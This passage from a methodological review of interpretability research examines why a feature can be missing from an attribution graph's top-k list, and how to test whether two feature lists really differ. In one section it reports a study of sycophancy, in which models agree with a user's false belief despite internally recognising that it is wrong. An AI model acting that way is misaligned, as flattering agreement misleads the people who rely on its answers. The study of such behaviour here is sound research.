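Another experiment shows that the hub's activity affects the model's predictions. Copying the activations of ten hub features from one Read prompt to an unrelated one changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, though never to the first prompt's answer. Copying them from Read prompts to Write prompts changed it in 185. Copying control features from the same layers never changed it, but the researchers chose those features by shifting the index numbers, so many were probably inactive in both prompts.

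### Testing the labels on new graphs

Mao and colleagues fixed the labels and scoring rules for six features before checking them on the 60 held-out graphs per operation. Each of the three features associated with Manage decisions counted as present in a graph if it ranked in that graph's top fifty.

| Feature | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L28 F75668 | UPDATE-associated | 0.733 | 0.917 | 0.815 |
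| L27 F159920 | DELETE-associated | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| L27 F98251 | NONE-associated | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.818 |

The paper counts all three labels as confirmed. "Associated" is fair, since the features appear in nearly every graph for their own decision. The DELETE feature is the least precise of the three, since four in ten graphs that contain it concern another decision. This may be partly because each graph's target is the model's preferred action, so the graph can include features that support several actions.

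The test also uses only graphs from Manage, one column of the wider table, so the results show how well a feature distinguishes between decisions, not whether it appears in Write and Read. Adding the 60 held-out graphs from each of those operations would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already traced them.

The groups of features are useful even though many single features are not very selective. Mao and colleagues collected 193 wrong answers from the 8B model and tried to identify which operation had failed in each. They reran the Read prompt, zeroing thirty features for each operation in turn, and attributed the error to the operation for which zeroing lowered the answer's probability most. This agreed with the assigned cause in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record of what happened. The difference is six cases, so the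 two methods performed about equally well.

### Two "Manage-only" features and one place in the table

The study names two features in the 8B model that appear only in Manage, L14 F24873 and L18 F71594. But its table of each operation's top thirty features by layer shows only one Manage feature in layers 0 to 18.

| Layers | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 19–26 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
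| 27–30 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 31–33 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| 34–35 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 29 | 30 |

The Manage column adds up to 29, so one feature is missing. The text gives 17 Manage features in layers 31 to 35, which matches the last two rows, so the missing feature is probably in an earlier layer. Changing the first entry to two would resolve both problems.

This is the simplest explanation, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it. The missing feature could also belong in layers 19 to 30. If so, one of the two named features is not in the top thirty, and "Manage-only" refers to some other list. The paper's layer counts are also inconsistent elsewhere. For Read in the 14B model, one table lists 17 of the top thirty features in layers 37 to 39, and another lists 21.

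Publishing the full lists with their counts would settle the question and show how strong the "Manage-only" claim is. Mao and colleagues report that these two features respond to what the user said, whatever the model then decides. Write prompts contain what the user said too, so the features may well be active on Write prompts without ranking in the top thirty.

### Presence in circuits for concepts

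The studies discussed so far trace what leads a model to output a particular token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead trace what makes a concept detectable inside the model. They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and built attribution graphs that explain each probe's score.

The choice of target changed the graphs considerably. For toxicity, a typical prompt had about 190 features only in the probe's graph, 347 only in the output token's graph, and 166 in both. Removing the features only in the probe's graph cut the average probe score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing those only in the output token's graph changed the next token every time but barely affected the score. Features can therefore be important for recognising toxicity and still be absent from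 the circuit for the model's output.

To find features that recur, Palit and colleagues recorded which features were among the 100 most active in each prompt's graph and used these records to predict the probe's score. The best predictors appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers interpret these features as a stable core shared by circuits that otherwise vary from prompt to prompt.

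This is evidence that the features appear consistently, but it doesn't show that they are selective, because the comparison is with random features on the same prompts. A feature that appears in every circuit for every concept would also get a high ratio. The ratio also doesn't show how often a feature appears. If a random feature appears in 4% of graphs, a feature six times as common is still missing from 76% of them.

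L0/F4345, one of the toxicity predictors, shows why the other columns matter. It appears in roughly half of the toxicity prompts, and its examples suggest that it responds to strong expletives and slurs. It also appears in 87 of 100 film-review prompts from the sentiment set, where it is about equally active on positive and negative reviews. The paper suggests that it marks the style of a film review in those prompts. A researcher who had studied only toxicity would have had no reason to doubt the feature's convincing label or its high presence rate.

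An apparently perfect contrast in presence rates can also mislead, because it may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than the task. L11/F9661 appears in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none for prompts that require only a memorised fact. But the examples that activate it are comparisons such as "formal or casual", and Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the grammar of questions that offer a choice. The reasoning prompts probably contain more such questions.

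Recording only a feature's presence also ignores the direction of its effect. L9/F15693 predicts a higher truthfulness score but a lower reasoning score, so a yes-or-no table would list it as shared by the two concepts even though its effects on them are opposite. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that presence also discards how strongly a feature is active.

They also compared the truthfulness and reasoning graphs directly, because these concepts seemed the most likely to share features, and found that the circuits are largely disjoint. For every combination of layers, the average Jaccard index was below 0.07. At any one layer, a pair of graphs shared fewer than about 40 features. By the final layers, around 460 features appeared only in the reasoning graph and 250 only in the truthfulness graph.

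The low overlap doesn't establish that the concepts use different mechanisms, because the comparison is between single prompts that differ in topic and grammar as well as in concept. One might be a statement about the capital of Japan and the other a question about a film director. Palit and colleagues note that the overlap between the reasoning and truthfulness graphs is within the low range they found for graphs of the same concept, so it may reflect the variety of prompts more than the difference between concepts. Comparing consensus circuits, with presence rates for both concepts, would remove much of that variation.

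## Why a feature may be missing from a top-k list

Suppose a feature has an attribution of 0.0101 in one task, which ranks it 29th, and 0.0097 in another, which ranks it 33rd. If k is 30, the feature is on the first task's list but not the second's, so it looks specific to the first task even though the two attributions differ by only 4%. If k were 35, the feature would be on both lists.

Falling just below the cut is one of several reasons why a feature can be missing, and each reason calls for a different check.

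| Why the feature is missing | How to check |
|---|---|
| It was inactive | Look up its activation on every token before ranking anything |
| It was active but had little attribution | Look up its attribution on each token and prompt |
| It was just below the cut | Report its score and rank, and try other values of k |
| Pruning removed it from the graph | Find the last step at which it was still there |
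| The dictionary failed to reconstruct it | Measure how much of the output the error nodes account for |
| A narrower feature absorbed it, or it split into several | Compare it with a linear probe for the same concept |
| It acts by changing attention patterns | Ablate it while letting attention change |
| Other features do the same job | Ablate those features as well |

If a feature is missing from one task's list because it is inactive on that task, this supports the claim that it responds only to the other task. Low attribution supports the claim that the model uses the feature only for the other task. If the feature is missing for any other reason, the model may be using it, or the information it represents, in both tasks.

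### Inactive features

The simplest check is to count the active features before ranking them. Elimadi (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The study tested whether adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small disturbances to its input, simplifies the model's circuits. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here are for the comparison model, which had ordinary training.

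The study used two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In Greater-Than, it has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Of the SAE's 12,288 features, 1,612 were active at the tokens that matter for IOI and 563 at those that matter for Greater-Than. A top-30 list for IOI would therefore omit about 10,700 inactive features and 1,582 active ones, without showing which were which.

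This count depends on which tokens the researcher examines. For IOI, these were the names and the final token, so a feature active only on "gave" would count as inactive. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, show that such features can matter. They traced attribution graphs in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text, to look for features that contribute to generating the bat in "a baseball bat on a table". They found five that were active on the words for the bat, and another five that were inactive on those words but respond to related ones such as "batter" and "glove".

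Suppressing the five related features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the five bat features were suppressed. A list ranked by activation on the words "baseball bat" would have missed all five related features.

A feature can also be inactive because another feature suppresses it. The graphs in *DifFRACT* trace a feature's value before ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so they can show what lowers an inactive feature's value. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. When they suppressed the dog features in prompts that asked for a dog, a cat appeared in one of 36 images, compared with 13 when they also inverted the suppressing feature. The two tests used different strengths, so they don't isolate the suppressor's effect, but they suggest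 that it helps keep the cat features inactive.

### Active features with little attribution

An active feature can have low attribution because the output barely depends on it, which is what a use claim needs. But the way researchers calculate attribution can also produce a low score. Elimadi uses this formula:

$$A_i=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\big(f_{i,t}^{\text{clean}}-f_{i,t}^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\Big]$$

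Here $Y$ is the model's score on the task, and $f_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. The "clean" prompt is the original, and the "corrupt" prompt is a changed version. For IOI, the corrupt prompt swaps the two names. The formula sums the rate-of-change shortcut that Marks and colleagues describe over tokens and averages it over prompts.

A feature that responds to any sentence with two people in it would be equally active on the original and corrupt prompts, so its attribution would be zero even if the model's output depended on it. Comparing the feature's activation on each prompt with zero, instead of with its activation on a corrupt prompt, would reveal such a feature.

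Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. A feature that contributes +0.02 on half of the prompts and −0.02 on the other half has an average contribution of zero. Mazur and colleagues note the same problem when summing a feature's contributions over positions in the prompt or image. They keep a helpful map of where each feature is active, but it doesn't show where the feature raised or lowered the target. Averaging the absolute contributions as well would identify these features.

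### How much a fixed k leaves out

Attribution usually has a long tail. The table shows how many features Elimadi needed to account for a given share of the total attribution, ignoring signs.

| Task | Active features | Features for 50% | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Greater-Than | 563 | 14 | 54 | 90 |

A top-30 list would cover more than half of the attribution for Greater-Than but less than half for IOI, so a feature's absence from the IOI list is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. The number of features needed to cover a given share of the attribution also depends on training. After adversarial training, it took 276 features to cover 90% of the attribution for IOI and 63 for Greater-Than.

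The share of attribution that a top-k list covers also varies between layers. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for the features behind stereotypes about race, gender and education in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They kept the 100 features with the highest attribution in each layer. These covered 75% to 85% of the attribution in most layers but only about 30% in layer 0, where most of the attribution came from features not on the list. Doubling the list to 200 typically added 5 to 10 percentage points.

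One alternative is to keep just enough features to reach a fixed share of the attribution, such as 80%. The lists then have equal coverage but different lengths, which limits how much they can overlap.

Attribution is only an estimate, so checking how the effect of ablation changes with k is also useful. Mao and colleagues did this for Write, the operation that extracts facts from a conversation. They zeroed between 5 and 100 of the most frequently recurring features and compared the effect with that of zeroing random features.

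| Model | 5 features | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.544 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.131 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.297 | 0.358 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.383 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

In the 4B model, the effect levels off at about 20 features. In the 8B model, it grows from 0.224 with 10 features to 0.358 with 100, and may still be growing at that point. If the growth is steady, the top 30 features, which the researchers use to compare tasks, produce about three quarters of the effect of the top 100. The researchers conclude that larger models spread Write over more features.

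The paper reports this sweep only for Write. The top ten Manage features had little effect in the 14B model. Without a sweep for Manage, it's unclear whether these features matter little or ten is too few.

Even when a circuit's parts are not features, it can need many more of them for a small gain in performance. Elimadi also built IOI circuits from connections between attention heads and MLPs. Keeping 1,000 of the 32,491 connections recovered 85% of the model's performance, but recovering 95% took 16,000. The study tried only certain sizes, so smaller circuits might have reached the same levels. Still, a connection missing from the 85% circuit could easily be part of the 95% one.

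### When a longer list doesn't help

Birardi and Paulo (2026) give a more extreme example in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their method runs a few related prompts and groups features that respond to them in similar ways. To test the groups, they suppress the features for one answer and amplify those for another, then check whether the model's answer changes.

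One test used questions about who founded the company behind a product. For six products other than Facebook, the researchers tried to change the model's answer to Facebook's founder. They amplified the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential Facebook features, or all 67, at four strengths. Only amplifying all 67 ever produced the target answer. In one example, when the top ten were amplified, the model began its answer with computer code.

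This is good evidence that the ten most influential features were not enough, but the experiment included only one target and no number of features between 10 and 67. The weakest amplification strength was 20, whereas many successful changes elsewhere in the study used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Amplification also tests whether features can force an answer, which may take more features than the model normally needs.

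In another test, the ranking itself seems to have been a problem. The aim was to make the model answer "Austin", the capital of Texas, when asked for the capital of another state. A person had already picked 22 features from the graph for a prompt about Dallas, and amplifying features from this set worked for 38 of the 49 other states. The 100 most influential features in the graph worked for six states, and the top 200 for only one.

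The comparison is not entirely fair to the ranked lists, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the hand-picked features for each state and counted a success if any of them worked, but tried only one combination for each ranked list. When each combination is counted separately, the hand-picked features still did better, with a 26% success rate and an average of only four features per attempt, compared with a 12% success rate for the top 100.

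The top 200 features may have done worse than the top 100 because the additional features interfered with the useful ones, so the useful features may have been in the ranked lists. Still, the result shows that a high rank doesn't reliably identify features that can change the answer, and that increasing k doesn't solve this problem.

### Pruning and truncation nodes

A feature usually must pass several filters to appear on a task's list. Mao and colleagues kept at most 4,096 feature nodes per graph, pruned each graph to retain 80% of the total influence, and kept between 50 and 200 recurrent features per task before comparing the top 30.

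Keeping only the top features in each graph before counting how often they recur can greatly exaggerate a small difference in rank. If a researcher keeps the top twenty, a feature that ranks 20th on each of 200 prompts gets a recurrence count of 200, while one that ranks 21st on all of them gets zero. To find out which step removed a feature, a researcher can record the last step at which it was still present on each prompt. This record would show, for example, whether the hub feature missing from mem0's Manage list was in the Manage graphs.

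The size of a graph also depends on how much computing time the researcher allows. Mazur and colleagues start from the feature they want to explain and work backwards, tracing the inputs of the most influential features first. On 30 test graphs, they compared limits of 500 and 1,500 traced features. The higher limit roughly doubled the number of nodes left after pruning, from 317 to 652, so about half of the nodes in the larger graphs would have been absent under the lower limit. The larger graphs were barely better at predicting the effects of ablation, with the correlation rising from 0.658 to 0.691.

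When the budget runs out, there are always some features whose contribution is known but whose own inputs haven't been traced. *DifFRACT* records these in truncation nodes:

1. Collect the untraced features at each layer and position, keeping text and image features separate.
2. Add up their contributions to each feature that remains in the graph.
3. If the sum is at least 0.001 in size, replace them with a single truncation node that makes the same contribution.
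4. Keep every truncation node when pruning the graph.

The graph also has the usual error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Mazur and colleagues recommend reporting truncation nodes and error nodes separately, because large truncation nodes mean that the budget was too small, while large reconstruction errors mean that the transcoders need improving.

A truncation node shows how much was cut but not which features. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within it, so a small node may contain important features. Researchers making a selectivity claim should also save the list of features in each node, so that anyone can look up the feature they claim is selective.

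### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

No ranking can include a feature that the dictionary doesn't have. Mazur and colleagues measured how much this might matter by dividing the total input to each target feature among the parts of its pruned graph. The table shows the averages.

| Source of the input | Text features | Image features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 84.1% | 46.1% |
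| Truncation and reconstruction errors | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| The prompt or the noisy image | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions below the minimum size | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Nodes and edges removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The graphs explain text features well but account for only about half of the input to image features, so a feature's absence from an image graph is much weaker evidence than its absence from a text graph. The published figures combine the two kinds of error, so they don't show how much a larger budget would help. They also add contributions with their signs, so a total could be small because larger positive and negative contributions cancel.

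Sometimes an SAE's dictionary can't be used to find a task's features. Shan and Mueller wanted to repeat their ablations on Meta's Llama models, but the attributions from the available SAEs were zero or too low to be reliable. The models could still do the tasks, so the features were missing because of a problem with the SAEs.

A researcher can test whether the dictionary preserves information about a particular concept by training one linear probe on the model's activations and another on the dictionary's reconstruction of them. If only the first probe detects the concept, the dictionary has lost that information.

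### Absorption and splitting

Even when the dictionary has a feature for a concept, absorption by a narrower feature can keep the broader one from activating on some inputs where the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this effect in *A is for Absorption* by studying how Google's Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word.

In one SAE, feature 6510 appears to respond to words that start with S. It identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe can still detect the S. Feature 1085 is active instead, and the examples that activate it most strongly are all versions of "short".

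Chanin and colleagues showed that feature 1085 also carries first-letter information. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's is, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect when they first removed the part of its direction that matches the probe.

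Absorption happens because SAE training penalises total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each has to activate both at a strength of 1 whenever the word is "short", for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activity alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.4, which lowers the penalty.

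Absorption depends on one concept always implying another. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the narrower one. They also report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't solve the problem.

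Absorption can make a general feature look specific. Suppose one set of prompts asks for the first letter of "snake" and another asks for the first letter of "short". If feature 6510 is active on "snake" but not "short", it could appear only on the first list, even though the model uses the same information for both. Similarly, a feature for things that have ended could be missing from the list for deletion prompts if most of those prompts contain the word "sold" and a "sold" feature has absorbed the general one.

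Researchers can check whether another feature has absorbed the general concept by training a linear probe for the concept and looking for inputs that the probe detects but the original feature doesn't. If another feature is active on those inputs, ablating it with and without the probe's direction shows whether that feature has absorbed the concept.

Feature splitting, in which several features each cover a recognisable part of a concept, is easier to spot. In another SAE for the same model, one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those with a capital "L". Splitting can push a concept off a list. If a feature with an attribution of 0.018 splits into two features with attributions of 0.009 each, both would be too low for either list in the opening example.

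Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, adding the second feature sharply raises the F1 score, so both are needed to cover the concept. A researcher can then add up the attributions of the split features before comparing tasks.

### Features that act through attention

Most attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends. Suppose a feature activates when a new fact and a stored one concern the same car, and makes the model attend to the stored fact. The graph would show the information moved from the stored fact, but no edge would represent the feature's role in moving it.

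Mao and colleagues limit their negative results to the MLP pathway they traced. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, zeroing the top ten Write or Read features under mem0 had no detectable effect, yet the full system answered 34% of the questions correctly. The model may rely on attention for these operations, or spread them over more than ten features. The result also depends on the prompts, because zeroing the same model's Write features did have a clear effect under A-MEM.

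One can check whether a feature acts partly through attention by ablating it twice, once with attention patterns fixed and once with them free to change. If the effect is much larger when they are free, the feature probably does. Birardi and Paulo chose features from graphs with fixed attention but let attention change when testing them, and they suggest that this mismatch explains some of their failures. Kamath and colleagues' method for explaining attention patterns could show which features are responsible.

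### Redundant features

Finally, a feature may be missing because other features have the same effect on the output. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A small change in either feature also has no effect, so a gradient-based method would give both an attribution of zero, and neither would make the list.

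After a feature is ablated, later parts of the model can also change their behaviour to compensate. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important feature look unimportant in an ablation test.

Elimadi checks for both problems with conditional co-ablation, which removes a component's likely substitutes and then tests whether the component has become necessary. Elimadi applied this test to small circuits of 10 to 14 attention heads and MLPs, not to SAE features. At that scale, accounting for backup components didn't change which of the two models did better.

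To claim that a feature is selective for one task, a researcher would need to run this test on both tasks. The feature might have a substitute in only one of them, and it could then be missing from that task's list even though the model can use it for both.

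## Testing whether two feature lists really differ

Any of these reasons can also lower the overlap between two whole lists, so a small Jaccard index doesn't by itself show that two tasks use different features. It helps to compare the index with that of two random lists, which shows how much overlap to expect when tasks have nothing in common, and with that of two lists for the same task, which shows how much lists differ when the task stays the same.

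### Chance overlap

Suppose two lists of $k$ features are random draws from the same pool of $N$ features. Each feature on the first list has a $k/N$ chance of being on the second, so the lists share $k^2/N$ features on average. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they share exactly $s$:

$$P(s)=\binom{k}{s}\binom{N-k}{k-s}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Adding the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger overlap gives a p-value, the chance that two random lists would share at least that many features.

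The result of the test depends heavily on the pool of features the lists are drawn from. In Mao and colleagues' 8B model, the top-30 lists for Write and Read share six features, and those for Write and Manage share three. The pool could be the roughly 2,100 features in an average pruned Write graph, or the recurrent features that the researchers kept for each task, which numbered at most 200.

| Pool | Average shared | Chance of sharing none | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
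|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.4 | 65% | 0.8% | About 2 in a million |
| 200 | 4.5 | 0.5% | 87% | 28% |

Three shared features are well above chance with the larger pool but slightly below it with the smaller one, where even six would be unremarkable. The pool matters just as much when two lists share nothing, as with Write and Manage in the 14B model. Random lists from a pool of 2,100 usually share nothing, so with a pool that size, the result would not be evidence that the two operations share fewer features than chance predicts.

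The pool should contain the features that could realistically have made either list. If it were the whole dictionary, with 163,840 features in each of 36 layers, six shared features would be about 39,000 times the number expected by chance, mainly because almost all features in the dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. Restricting the pool to features that recur in both tasks makes it too small, because it excludes features that recur in only one.

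A difference in pool size can also look like a difference between models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small language models to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They compared the top-ten lists of connection groups from ordinary models with those from versions in which 75% of the weights are fixed at zero. The average Jaccard index was about 0.14 for eight-layer models and 0.41 for four-layer models, but random lists scored 0.14 and 0.39. Neither result was clearly above chance, so the higher index doesn't show that the smaller models have more in common.

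The result also depends on how the random lists are drawn. In another comparison, the observed index was 0.163. Random lists averaged 0.126 when every group was equally likely to be drawn, and only 4% of them matched the observed value. The average rose to 0.155, and 32% matched, when higher-scoring groups were more likely to be drawn. The second method is stricter, perhaps too strict. If both models give the same groups high scores, the random lists will tend to share those groups as well, which hides real agreement. A high p-value from this method therefore doesn't show that the models share nothing.

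### Allowing for layers

Important features often cluster in a few layers. If two lists both draw mainly on the last few layers, they will share more features by chance than $k^2/N$ suggests. The expected overlap is then

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{a_\ell\,b_\ell}{N_\ell}$$

where $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the numbers of features that the two lists have in layer $\ell$, and $N_\ell$ is the number of features that the pool has there.

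This could change how the memory results should be interpreted. In the 8B model, 27 of the 30 Write features and 26 of the 30 Read features are in the last five layers, compared with 17 of the Manage features. The table shows the overlap expected by chance if a pool of 2,100 features were spread evenly over the model's 36 layers.

| Operations | Shared | Expected, ignoring layers | Expected, allowing for layers |
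|---|---|---|---|
| Write and Read | 6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Read and Manage | 5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Write and Manage | 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

On this assumption, Write and Manage would share three or more features by chance about a quarter of the time. Relative to chance, Read would overlap more with Manage than with Write, which weakens the case for separate content and routing groups. The candidate features are probably not spread evenly across layers, so these figures show only that the correction could matter. Calculating it properly would require knowing the number of candidate features in each layer.

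A layer-stratified permutation test makes the same correction by simulation:

1. Count the features that the two lists share.
2. Within each layer, shuffle the labels of the features in one task's ranking, so that each layer keeps its number of listed features.
3. Count the shared features again.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and find how often the shuffled lists share at least as many features as the real ones.

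Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applies this test to attention heads, checking whether a model uses the same heads to judge whether a statement is true and to respond to a user who states a false belief. Going along with the user's belief is called sycophancy. For each task, Pandey used 200 pairs of prompts and ranked heads by how much their average output differed between prompts with a correct answer and prompts with an incorrect one. The two tasks used different facts.

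Pandey set the length of each list to the square root of the number of heads, so that the overlap expected by chance is always about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the lists shared 13 of 15 heads. Across twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. In each of the eight models that Pandey tested with layer-stratified shuffling, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 matched the real overlap.

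### Unrelated tasks share features too

Two feature lists can easily overlap more than chance would predict, because most tasks share some general machinery. In Pandey's study, even sentiment and topic tasks produced four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the true-or-false task with a question-answering task that still involved correctness left the overlap at 13 of 15. Removing the correctness element reduced it to five, which would still pass a test against chance. Overlap with an unrelated task is therefore a more useful baseline than overlap between random lists.

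Pandey found a similar pattern with SAE features in layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The top-100 lists for sycophancy and truth judgements shared 41 features. But the list for classifying film reviews as positive or negative also shared 24 features with the sycophancy list and 32 with the truth-judgement list. Two random lists would share only 0.15 features on average, so most of the 41 shared features could reflect evaluation in general.

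The result also shows why a ratio to chance is hard to interpret. The table gives the overlap between sycophancy and truth judgements for lists of different lengths.

| List length | Shared features | Share of list | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 1,311 |
| 50 | 12 | 24% | 315 |
| 100 | 41 | 41% | 269 |
| 200 | 94 | 47% | 154 |
| 500 | 229 | 46% | 60 |

The lists have more in common as they grow, yet the ratio to chance falls by a factor of more than 20. The ratio also depends on the size of the dictionary. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the top-100 lists shared 38 features, almost as many as in Llama, but the ratio was only 62 because the dictionary is about a quarter of the size. A ratio to chance is useful only alongside the number of shared features, the list length and the size of the pool.

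### The noise floor

To support a claim of selectivity, a researcher must show that the lists for two tasks differ more than two lists for the same task would. A test against chance doesn't show this, because it only measures whether the lists overlap more than random lists would. To measure the noise floor, which is how much lists for the same task differ, the researcher can randomly split a task's prompts in half, make a list from each half, and calculate the Jaccard index between the two lists.

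*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) did this for circuits that language models use to grade text. The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs. Each prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. For each task, the researchers split the prompts in half ten times and compared the top 100 connections from each half. The table shows the average Jaccard index for three of their five models.

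| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Helpfulness of a response | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Positivity of a review | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The reported range for circuits from different tasks is 0.24 to 0.49. An overlap index of 0.35 between two tasks would be strong evidence of a difference if both tasks had within-task values around 0.75. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, it would be no evidence, because two circuits for grammar have an index no higher than 0.35.

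The noise floor depends on the number of prompts. For reviews in Gemma-3-12B, the within-task index was 0.22 with 145 pairs of prompts and 0.47 with 500. Each half uses only half of the prompts, so comparing the halves understates the full list's stability. A fair test therefore compares lists made from equal numbers of prompts, such as half of task A's prompts and half of task B's.

A permutation test can make this comparison precise. It pools the prompts from both tasks, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and builds a list from each group. Repeating this many times shows how much two lists differ by chance. If the random groups give indices between 0.45 and 0.65, an index of 0.50 between the real tasks is no evidence of a difference, while an index of 0.11 is strong evidence. The test takes little compute once each prompt has its own attributions, because it only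 recombines them.

### Variants of one task

Random halves contain the same mixture of wording and difficulty, so they understate how much a list would change with a new set of prompts. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instruction in their prompts, the resulting circuits had an index of 0.42 to 0.75 with the originals, roughly the same as when they resampled the data. When they also renamed labels such as "Sentence 1", the index fell further, in one case to 0.18, which is below the range they give for different tasks.

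Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied this kind of variation in three models. They made 32 versions of four tasks, including IOI and simple addition, by changing the wording, complexity or type of content. They tested whether the circuit from one version could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. They counted a circuit as failing only if it did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

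Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and seven in neither. The median Jaccard index for the most important 5% of connections in these three groups was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45. Two circuits for the same task can therefore differ in about half of their combined connections and still be interchangeable. Median overlap was also almost the same for circuits that worked in both directions and those that worked in only one, so it did not distinguish them.

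The clearest pattern came from prompts that list eight objects in labelled boxes and ask what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had an index of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. The circuit for the first position recovered 93% of the model's performance on prompts about that position but 27% on prompts about the eighth. If one set of prompts asks mostly about early boxes and another mostly about late ones, their feature lists could differ even though the task is the same.

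### Specialisation that disappears on testing

A difference can exceed the noise floor and still mean little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and the model had to predict "D". The researchers built one set of prompts from each of four word-frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands. They traced three circuits per set in each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models.

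| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The 95% interval for every gap excludes zero, so word frequency affects which connections appear. But in the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band already differ in more than 60% of their combined connections, and comparing circuits from different bands raises that figure by only about two percentage points. A researcher who traced one circuit per band would see low overlap and could easily attribute it to frequency.

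Makou and colleagues then examined connections that appeared in the circuits for only one set of words. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three circuits for that set. They added the connections to a core shared by every set and measured the improvement in accuracy. On average, accuracy on other sets improved 81% to 97% as much as on the set whose circuits contained the connections. Random connections helped far less, so the seemingly specific ones do contribute to the task, but for common and rare words alike. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

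The method can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the model. In these models, the method found differences in both structure and function. They did not test features within a component, so feature lists may be more or less stable than these circuits. Still, the finding is a good reason to repeat the whole tracing process several times before calling any part specific.

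### Ties

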